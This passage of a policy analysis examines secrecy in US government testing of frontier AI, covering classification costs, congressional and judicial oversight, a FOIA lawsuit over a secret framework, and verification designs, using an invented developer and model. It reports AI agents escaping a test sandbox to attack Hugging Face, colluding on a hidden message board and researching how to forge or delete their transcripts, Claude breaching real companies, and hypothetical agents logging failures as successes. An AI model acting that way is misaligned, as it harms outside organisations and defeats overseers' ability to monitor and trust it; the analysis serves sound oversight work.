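The 2023 leak of military documents began when Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman with a clearance, put classified material on a closed server of the chat service Discord. The documents spread to Twitter and other networks, and the Air Force opened an inquiry in April, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. WBUR (2023) called it the most consequential intelligence leak in years.

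His unit had plenty of warning. The Independent reported that supervisors saw behaviour between July 2022 and January 2023 that they should have reported, so up to nine months passed between the first of these signs and the inquiry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, some members of the unit knew of as many as four questionable incidents. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues deliberately failed to report their concerns and that the unit had a poor security culture (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*). The written rules were adequate, and the Air Force disciplined fifteen people for not following them.

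OpenAI found the recorder about two days after Alfozan allegedly planted it, and Anthropic shut Cathedral out on the day it noticed the activity. Comparing the government's slower responses with these is unfair to the government, because nobody can count the thefts that companies haven't noticed. The leaks of classified material are also weak evidence of how often classification fails, since the government holds an enormous number of secrets that have never leaked. But they show that people with clearances can be disloyal or incompetent, and that the government can take years to notice a loss.

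Acceleration data is easier to protect than hacking tools in one respect, because it goes out of date sooner. A 2013 flaw could still shut down a hospital in 2017, but a rival would gain almost nothing in 2026 from learning Northmoor's 2023 speed-up. Such figures need to stay secret for months, far less than the default ten years of classification.

### What secrecy costs the testing

Few people both understand frontier AI research and hold a clearance. No public count exists, but the pay gap gives some idea of the problem. The Star-Advertiser reported that in 2017 the NSA's young hackers were lucky to earn $80,000 a year, and that those who left routinely found jobs paying well over $100,000. An experienced AI researcher can earn far more than that at a developer. The agencies that share the work are also understaffed. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and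 nearly all of its senior career officials under the current administration.

Clearances are normally open only to US citizens, which excludes a large part of the field. Like the June export directive, a classified evaluation would shut out a developer's own foreign employees. If the person who designed Northmoor's experiments were Canadian, CAISI's analysts couldn't show her a classified report on the experiments' flaws.

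Classification also delays findings from reaching the developer. Suppose CAISI's evaluators discover in March that Heron's agents have been recording some failed experiments as successes, which inflates Northmoor's threefold figure. If the finding is in a classified report, somebody has to write a version for Northmoor's engineers and get it approved for release. By May, the engineers may have used the unreliable agents to plan their next model. The nuclear tests of Claude already work under this kind of restriction, and Anthropic receives only general guidance from them.

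Mistakes elsewhere can also go undetected for longer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own past cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents, some dating back to April, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a company that wasn't looking could easily have missed them.

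A classified warning to Anthropic's cleared staff might have started the same search. But the government would first have had to realise that Anthropic had the same problem, which Anthropic itself didn't know. A public disclosure reaches every laboratory with a similar test, including ones the government hasn't thought of. Senator Budd's office argued similarly that CAISI should be allowed to publish because open findings benefit "future researchers" and the wider field.

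### Methods and pace

Some acceleration data would show a competitor how to speed up its research, while other data shows only how fast a company or the industry is progressing. A useful test is whether a rival's engineers would do anything differently after reading the data.

| Data | What a rival could learn | How much secrecy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code, prompts and training methods behind a speed-up | How to copy it | Strong protection while the method gives an advantage |
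| Detailed records of failed experiments | Which expensive mistakes to avoid | The same |
| Computing power given to each research project | Which ideas the company is betting on | Strong protection, perhaps for a year |
| Agents' success rates by type of task | Where agents are worth trying | Little, unless the categories are very narrow |
| A company's overall speed-up | Roughly how far ahead it is | A delay of a few months at most |
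| An industry-wide average | How fast the field is moving | None in most cases |

The time limits are judgments, and a breakthrough could justify longer ones. The developers' behaviour supports the general order. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to publish figures on how much research their agents do. When Anthropic decided which parts of METR's report would help its competitors, it withheld most of the detail but allowed the pace to be published.

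Publishing a pace figure can sometimes do harm. If Northmoor's speed-up jumped from 1.5 to 3 in a single quarter, its rivals would learn that a much better method existed, even if they didn't know what it was, and might move money into the search for it. A foreign government might also trust a figure checked by CAISI more than one from a company's publicity, which would make it more useful for planning. These are reasons to hold back a sudden change for a few months. They don't justify hiding the general trend, because rivals will see much of it anyway when they try Northmoor's next model.

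An average can also reveal a single company's figure. Suppose CAISI publishes an average speed-up of 2.2 for five developers, and four of them have announced their own figures of 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5. All five figures must add up to 11 and the four announced ones add up to 8, so anyone can work out that the fifth company, Northmoor, has a speed-up of 3. CAISI could avoid this by rounding the average or publishing a range.

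Methods need much stronger protection, and the government could sometimes justify classifying its own analysis of them, such as an NSA memo explaining how a foreign laboratory could reproduce Northmoor's training method. But CAISI usually doesn't need the method to find out how fast Northmoor is progressing. If it never asks for the code, prompts and training details, the government will have no copy for anyone to steal, and Northmoor can concentrate on guarding its own.

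## Who can check the government's work when it is secret?

Members of Congress, auditors and judges can see at least part of a classified evaluation, but few of them could tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one, and most of the researchers who could are not allowed to see it. Unclassified rules can also be hard to check if officials decline to publish them, even though nobody needs a clearance to read them. In August 2026, the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy asked for the government's framework for testing frontier models, waited twelve weeks and received almost nothing.

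Suppose the NSA runs fifty secret hacking tasks on Heron, the invented model from earlier, and decides that it isn't dangerous enough to count as a covered frontier model. The government also has an unclassified document on how it deals with developers such as Northmoor, which it keeps to itself. This is roughly what each overseer could see:

| Overseer | The classified evaluation | The unpublished rule |
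|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Most of it, in a secure room | All of it, if officials comply with a request |
| Science and commerce committees | Whatever the NSA agrees to show them | The same |
| Government Accountability Office | Some of it, through cleared auditors | All of it, in principle |
| Inspectors general | Almost everything in their own agency | The same |
| Courts | Whatever a judge asks to read in a lawsuit | The same |
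| Whistleblowers | What they worked on, which they may report only to authorised recipients | What they worked on, which some may also take to the press |
| Northmoor | What the NSA chooses to share | The text, if officials invited the company to read it |
| Outside researchers | Nothing, unless an agency brings them in | Nothing, unless somebody publishes it |
| The public | Nothing | Nothing, unless a FOIA request succeeds |

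### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress can read classified information because of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. The House and Senate intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, and the law requires the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Testing a commercial model may not count as an intelligence activity. If government lawyers decided that it didn't, the committees would have to ask for the results, and would probably get them because they help set the NSA's budget.

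NIST, and therefore CAISI, answers to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Their staff know more about measurement and technical standards than the staff of the committees that oversee the NSA, but fewer of them have clearances. The NSA could also argue that committees with no authority over it don't need its test results. Classifying more of the testing would therefore shift oversight from the two committees that know CAISI to those that oversee the NSA.

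Any congressional committee can ask the administration for an unclassified rule. In August 2026, senators asked it to explain its policy on access to AI models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, requests an unclassified answer within thirty days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argues that testing frontier models needs a basis in statute. The administration isn't obliged to reply to a letter. A committee can legally require a reply by issuing a subpoena, but this usually needs the support of its chair or a majority of its members, and a president can resist by claiming executive privilege.

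The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has a legal right to their records and employs auditors with security clearances, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its inquiries, and it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. CAISI would be easier to examine. An audit could establish, for instance, whether CAISI receives models early enough to test them properly. But GAO audits often take about a year, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

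### Inspectors general, judges and whistleblowers

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct from inside an agency and has a right to see nearly all of its records. If a White House aide pressed CAISI to soften a finding about Heron, the Commerce Department's inspector general could read the drafts and interview the staff. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some sensitive matters, but must explain the reasons to Congress. Inspectors general also have reason to fear for their jobs, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

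White House offices are harder to inspect. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which handled much of the new testing policy, has no inspector general, and neither does the White House science office.

Judges can act only when somebody with a legal grievance sues. They can read classified documents in private, although they usually defer to officials about the harm disclosure would do. A developer's customers may also have a grievance. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes litigation software, sued the government in June 2026 after the export directive to Anthropic cut off two models the company used. Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, said the company received no warning and never learned the criteria behind the decision, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

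A whistleblower's options depend heavily on whether the information is classified. Suppose a CAISI employee believes that managers hid Heron's nine failed stop tests and that the failures point to a serious public danger. If the results are withheld but not classified, federal law can protect the employee for telling a reporter, unless a statute forbids the disclosure. If the results are classified, the employee can lawfully take them only to authorised recipients, such as an inspector general. NSA employees have narrower protection and generally have to use official channels in either case.

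### Who has seen the framework?

A developer may know little about how its model was tested. The June order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the NSA could tell Northmoor that Heron fell below the threshold without revealing which tasks it failed. If the testers had set Heron up badly, Northmoor's engineers might notice, but only if they could see the set-up.

White House staff went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies that weren't invited may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

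People who attended or heard about the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but not open ones. During the thirty-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and the company's own employees would have restricted access. Nobody outside the meetings can check that last detail against the text, but if it is right, Northmoor could lose much of its use of Heron for a month, which would be expensive because the company relies on Heron for research.

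State lawmakers can't check the government's secret work either. Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court in Protect Democracy's case that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He was considering a bill on AI standards that covered cybersecurity and models' autonomy, which the federal framework may also address.

Investors made a similar complaint. Tom Chavez, who starts and funds technology companies, said secret rules favour large firms because start-ups lack government-relations departments to find out what the rules are. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, said they can plan around a burdensome rule but not an unknown one. All three were supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit, so they had a reason to stress the harm, but each described a decision he had to make within weeks.

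### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent almost identical FOIA requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the terms, participating companies and legal authority of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government find and fix software flaws.

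Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to speed up its requests. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, by the group's counsel (El-Mallawany, 2026), the National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than twenty days because of limited resources. The science office said the request had been sent the wrong way, and Protect Democracy sent it again. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't answer within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

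On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington and asked for the records by the end of the month. One reason was that GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. Congress had to decide whether to renew it without knowing how the programme worked. New models were also passing through the review every few weeks, so if Protect Democracy won in 2027, the records would show rules that officials had already applied many times.

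Protect Democracy's main argument was that it was not asking for classified material. Its *Complaint* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also first reported an unnamed White House official's remark that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone. Protect Democracy said it wanted the procedures and contracts around the secret benchmarks and the threshold, but not the benchmarks or threshold themselves. The government had already shown some of those procedures and contracts to private companies.

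The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. El-Mallawany told him she expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for producing more.

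They did reach an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found thirty records with sixty pages between them and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the office's letter and its index of the records:

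| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | Classified; barred by another law; internal or privileged |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal or privileged |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | Classified; barred by another law; company confidential |

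Officials cited the draft executive order as their record of the legal authority for both programmes. It reportedly includes an exchange between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what it may lawfully do. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may never have written any down, or their search may have missed them.

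The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal and notes that it came despite the September agreement. If that agreement covered only a schedule, as El-Mallawany's earlier remark suggests, the government could keep to it and still claim exemptions. As of its 6 November piece on the letter, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the claims were valid.

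### Classified, or only unpublished?

By citing FOIA's exemption for classified information, the government is asserting that at least some of the framework's seven pages are classified. Until 30 October, the framework seemed to be an unclassified document that officials preferred not to publish.

The White House official who implied in August that the document was not classified may have been speaking loosely, or may have meant all of it except a paragraph that gives the secret threshold. Officials could also have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it, which the rules permit under certain conditions. Or the claim that it is classified may be wrong. The letter's reported warning of "grave damage" to national security does not match the wording that defines any of the three classification levels.

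The August meeting makes it harder to believe that the whole text is classified. If it is, everyone who read it there needed a clearance. If the companies saw a version without the secret parts, the government could presumably give Protect Democracy the same version. Officials say they can't reasonably separate out any part for release, but a judge could read the seven pages in private in a few minutes and decide whether that is true.

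Even if a judge rejected the claim of classification, the government could still withhold the framework on either of two other grounds. The first is the exemption for internal advice. It seems weak for a finished policy that companies have already agreed to follow, because courts have generally refused to let agencies govern by secret rules. But the exemption also covers communications with the president, and that protection can extend to final documents. The second ground is the 2015 law behind GOLD EAGLE, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. That law fits a company's report of a software flaw better than it fits terms the government wrote.

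Officials kept the rules from the public for almost three months without publicly claiming that they were classified. When a lawsuit forced them to answer, classification was only one of several reasons they gave. They could treat AI acceleration data the same way. If Northmoor told CAISI that its research had become three times as fast, officials could simply not mention the figure, and an outsider would have to know to ask for it.

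That could matter soon, because nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. A government that tried to pace development would need acceleration data to decide when to slow the companies down. The companies would want to check its figures, as would anyone who expected to benefit from faster progress.

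FOIA requests are slow even when secrecy is not in dispute. Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Protect Democracy got its refusal quickly by comparison, probably because it sued.

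### What the critics object to

The broadest criticism of the June order's secrecy came from Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and leaves no way to obtain the benchmarking criteria or results through FOIA. Small companies, academics and journalists therefore can't find out how the government set its threshold or whether it applies it consistently.

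Hickok is right about the missing summary, which would have been easy to require. The other two points are slightly overstated. GAO's powers come from statute, so it can audit the programme if a committee asks, even if the order doesn't provide for it. People can still file FOIA requests, although the NSA would almost certainly refuse to release its benchmarks and would probably win in court.

Hickok compared the scheme with the approval of medicines and the regulation of car safety, where agencies publish their criteria, invite comments and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually read. Those regulators can keep a product off the market, a power the June order does not give the NSA. The comparison fits better if developers feel they cannot release a model without the government's approval. She also doubted that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems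 for them. She is probably right, since the agency's main job is to spy on foreigners.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, Mingyan Liu argued that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

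The mistakes could be ordinary. Suppose a software fault makes ten of the NSA's fifty tasks impossible to solve. Heron solves 28 tasks and the threshold is 31, so the director decides that Heron isn't covered. But the threshold was meant to be 62%, and Heron solved 70% of the 40 working tasks. An outside expert reviewing the results might have wondered why no model had ever solved the other ten. The people who wrote the test have less reason to look for such faults if they also set the threshold and interpret the score.

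The order provides some checks, because the director shares the benchmarking work with the Treasury and CISA and must consult other officials. But all of them belong to the same administration, and only CISA comes close to the NSA's knowledge of hacking. The Brennan Center noted in June that CISA had had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. Liu wanted independent assessors to examine the standard while cleared officials kept the final decision.

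The Brennan Center was less concerned with secrecy than with who would be in charge. It asked what would happen if the government's testers and the developer still disagreed after thirty days about how serious a flaw was. The developer could legally release the model but might fear retaliation. The Brennan Center also pointed to the influence of people outside government. David Sacks had left his White House post in March, but he reportedly helped persuade Trump to postpone the order in May and dropped his objections once the review period fell from ninety days to thirty. The Brennan Center argued that only Congress could set up and fund an independent testing authority.

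Some criticism came from people who otherwise sympathised with the administration. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He supported the NSA's part in the testing and called its expertise critical. He worried that adversaries would steal American technology or tamper with models' training data. He nevertheless asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". One of his reasons was that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, which secret reports couldn't have done.

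*The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, objected that a few large companies knew the rules and their competitors didn't. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, but accepted that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

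### Is a secret briefing enough?

One answer to the critics is that Congress can oversee the programme in private. The intelligence committees already supervise other secret work, and they could cut the NSA's money or change the law if they disliked what they learned. This is a real check, though outsiders may underrate it because they don't see it operating.

A briefing is much less useful to somebody who can't discuss it. In 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on an NSA programme that intercepted Americans' international communications without warrants. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. The public found out about it more than two years later. A senator who heard that Heron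 had solved 28 of 50 tasks would have the same difficulty. She would need to ask a specialist whether 50 tasks were enough and whether the testers had given Heron the right tools. Most specialists work at universities, research groups and AI companies.

The government forced two of Anthropic's models offline ten days after the order, which weakens another defence the administration can offer, that the scheme is voluntary and a developer who dislikes secret rules can stay out. The option to stay out also doesn't help people who never had a choice. Rothrock said that a reported hundred or so approved organisations received early access to models, and that Legion had no way to apply and didn't know whether its competitors were among them.

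The strongest argument for secrecy is that attackers learn from published weaknesses. The White House defended its position partly by saying that some of the evaluation has to stay secret, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). Hickok conceded this point for the benchmarks, since a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. The argument supports keeping the NSA's tasks and any unfixed flaws secret. It doesn't obviously support secrecy about the length of a review, how to appeal a decision or the qualifications of a trusted partner. For example, knowing that banks could apply for early access to Heron wouldn't help a hacker break into one.

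### How often do officials classify too much?

Outsiders have reason not to accept more secrecy on trust, because officials have a poor record of classifying only what is dangerous to release. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that the government too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how it made policy. The commission wanted Congress to write the basic principles of secrecy into law, but Congress never did.

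Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for security and counterintelligence policy, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read for it should never have been classified. In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to review their agencies' classification practices. Since 1996, an appeals panel drawn from several agencies has released at least part of the disputed material in most of the cases it has decided.

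None of this gives an error rate for AI evaluations. Haave and Kean gave only impressions, and the panel sees an unusual selection of documents because people probably appeal when they expect to win. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Reform Government Secrecy* says the country classifies "far too many secrets" but gives no figure. Still, people with very different jobs have reported overclassification for decades, and officials' incentives help to explain it. An analyst risks little by marking a harmless page Secret but could lose their career by leaving a dangerous one unmarked. Analysts have even more reason to be cautious in a new field such as AI testing, where nobody yet knows which results are harmless.

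### What OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how the attack happened, why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. It planned to restrict its test agents' internet access, isolate the tests better and monitor them more closely.

On the same day, METR published an analysis it had done with Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation. The two organisations reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate on a message board, and about 700 of them then joined the attack. Some agents had also researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts.

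Some of the details OpenAI published could help an attacker. Somebody building malicious agents might learn from how these agents coordinated, and a description of failed safeguards could point to similar weaknesses at other laboratories. OpenAI published them anyway, which let every other developer look for the same faults in its own tests. Protect Democracy used the episode to argue that openness makes AI safer. It also cited an essay by Jake Taylor, whom it described as CAISI's founding director. Taylor wanted the federal government to create public, standardised testing tools, and thought the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed the risk of disclosing them.

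The comparison with the NSA is limited because OpenAI invited the evaluators in, controlled their access, and could hardly have stayed silent about an attack on another company. OpenAI was also explaining a failure that had already happened, whereas the NSA's tasks may depend on flaws that attackers could still use. The two reports are therefore good evidence that experts can explain a serious AI incident publicly within weeks, but much weaker evidence that the NSA could safely publish its benchmarks.

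Protect Democracy had a narrower question, which was whether the framework tested for escapes like the one in July. Evaluators were trying to prevent another one and didn't know the answer. The government could answer this question more easily, because officials could say yes or no without describing any tasks.

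## How could the data stay secret and the findings be checked?

The government could keep most of a developer's records secret and still let outsiders check what officials conclude from them. Two US institutions already publish findings from secret work. Neither deals with AI, and each has weaknesses that a scheme for AI acceleration data would need to avoid.

### What a nuclear safety board and a surveillance report publish

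Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to check safety at the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board is an independent agency with up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has its own staff with security clearances, some of them stationed permanently at the main weapons sites. It publishes its recommendations, its letters to the department and regular short reports from the sites, but leaves out classified details, so a reader can learn that workers at a plutonium facility skipped a safety check but not what they were making.

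The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each of the board's recommendations, but the board can't fine anyone or close a building. By law, it doesn't judge the safety of the weapons themselves. It also depends on the Department of Energy for access to facilities and documents. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting which ones the board could examine, and the following year Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access.

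The second institution publishes counts. Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence releases a statistical report on how often the agencies used their main surveillance powers. The names of the targets stay secret, but the report shows, for example, that the number of foreigners targeted under one large programme rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 269,000 in 2023.

According to the report for 2021, the FBI searched that programme's data for information about Americans up to 3.4 million times. More than half of those searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers. A year later, the government changed its counting method and put the figure for the same period at about 3 million. Without the notes on method, a reader could have taken the first figure as evidence of a huge expansion of spying on Americans, or the second as a fall in the number of searches.

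The agencies do the counting themselves, and readers can't reproduce the counts. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' communications the programme picks up, the number its critics most want. A yearly report would also be too slow to keep up with AI acceleration.

### Five designs

A scheme for AI could borrow from both institutions. These are the main options:

| Design | Who sees the secret records | Who decides what comes out | How it could fail |
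|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summaries on a fixed schedule | Agency staff | The agency, using a set template | Officials write something too vague to check |
| Cleared outside assessors | The assessors and the agency | The agency | The assessors need the agency's next contract |
| Cleared advisory board | Board members, as far as the agency allows | The agency, unless a law lets the board publish | Officials ignore the board or dismiss it |
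| Reports to Congress required by law | Committee members and cleared staff | Congress sets the topics and the agency writes the report | The important parts go into a classified annex |
| Calculations without access to the data | The developer | The developer approves each calculation | The developer supplies false records |

A fixed schedule helps because people notice a missing report. The template should require numbers, such as how many models CAISI tested, how many it received with reduced safeguards, and how often it disagreed with a developer about a result. It is harder to be vague with a number than under a heading about risk, where an official can write "no significant change".

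The government can abolish an advisory board as quickly as it sets one up. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies. A board for AI would be safer if, like the nuclear safety board, it had fixed terms for its members, its own staff and a legal right to documents.

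Congress could also require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a bill that would do this, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act. The article also suggests separating the rule for selecting models from the tests themselves. Officials would publish a measure of computing power or capability, as they do for exports of computer chips, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. They would keep the hacking tasks classified.

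### Assessors with clearances

Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, which criticised the NSA director's double role, proposed as a remedy that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the government's standards for testing models. These centres are privately run but work almost entirely for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

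They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The arrangement resembles FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it.

Liu concedes that another layer of review takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres are already equipped for the work. Time is limited because the government has a model for at most thirty days, but an assessor could do much of the checking before the model arrives, for instance by asking whether anyone has ever solved each of the NSA's fifty tasks. That would have exposed the ten impossible tasks in the earlier example without using any of the time set aside for Heron.

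The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose and pay the assessors. A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a research centre for the Department of Commerce, whose tasks would include measuring and evaluating AI models. This new centre could check the NSA's work without depending on the Department of Defense for its budget, but it would take longer to build and need its own cleared staff.

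Either arrangement would define who qualifies as an assessor more fully than the White House accord does. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves "independent" undefined, though Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from a stricter definition.

Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. With such criteria, Legion, the small software company that couldn't find out how to apply for early access, would at least have known whether it qualified.

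### Calculating a figure without seeing the records

CAISI is already working on another approach with OpenMined, the non-profit it signed a research agreement with in March 2026. *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) describes their work on ways to test AI when intellectual property, data protection or national security prevents people from sharing the data, the model or the benchmark. CAISI and OpenMined plan to use OpenMined's software, PySyft, which lets a researcher analyse information without seeing it or receiving a copy.

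If CAISI wanted a figure from Northmoor's research logs, a session could go like this:

1. Northmoor keeps the logs on its own server and gives CAISI an invented dataset with the same columns.
2. A CAISI analyst writes a program and tries it out on the invented data.
3. Northmoor checks that the program won't copy out individual records, then runs it on the real logs.
4. The analyst receives only the result.

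As with an industry average, subtraction can still expose a secret. An analyst who asks for the company's total and then for the total without one team can work out that team's figure. Northmoor could refuse the second question or add a small random error to each answer.

A related technique, secret sharing, would let companies calculate an industry average without revealing their own figures to anyone. Suppose Northmoor has automated 42% of its research tasks and two rivals, Alder and Birch, have automated 30% and 24%. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

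| | Northmoor receives | Alder receives | Birch receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Northmoor | 17 | −5 | 30 | 42 |
| From Alder | 8 | 40 | −18 | 30 |
| From Birch | −10 | 12 | 22 | 24 |
| Sum | 15 | 47 | 34 | 96 |

Each company announces only the sum of the numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 96, so the average is 32%. Alder can't work out Northmoor's 42 from the −5 it has seen. Real systems draw the numbers from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share looks random. Alder and Birch could still work out Northmoor's figure by pooling what they know, so the method protects companies better when more of them take part.

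Both techniques protect the data, but neither shows that the data is true. If Northmoor enters 22 instead of 42, the arithmetic will still be correct but the average will be wrong, so somebody still has to inspect the records behind the number.

### What Congress has proposed

CAISI couldn't do much of this on its present budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the baseline at $11 million and say the administration has requested $28 million for 2027. The extra money would pay for cyber, chemical and biological testing, work on Chinese models, and "assessing the state of AI progress". The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its funding bill on 12 November, six weeks after the financial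 year began.

Two proposals would write CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June 2026. Obernolte also drafted the much broader *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The terms below come from the 16 June text of the first bill and the 2 June discussion draft of the second.

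| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| CAISI's place | In NIST, with an optional study of a move | In the Commerce Department, but not necessarily in NIST |
| Power over developers | None | Licenses their auditors and refers violations to the attorney general |
| CAISI's own evaluations | The director may publish them | No general duty to publish |
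| Audit findings | No audits | CAISI publishes periodic summaries, with redactions |
| Information from developers | Closed to FOIA, and public only with the developer's consent | The same |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |

The House Science Committee approved the first bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million, less than the administration requested, and Congress must still provide the money separately. Transformer attributes the figure to a House rule that stops a new bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right number might be higher than the amendments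 proposed.

The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records that one amendment directly concerning acceleration passed by voice vote. It calls for CAISI to evaluate trends in autonomous AI research and development. If it became law, CAISI would have a statutory reason to ask Northmoor how much of its research Heron does. But the bill gives CAISI no regulatory power, so Northmoor could decline to answer.

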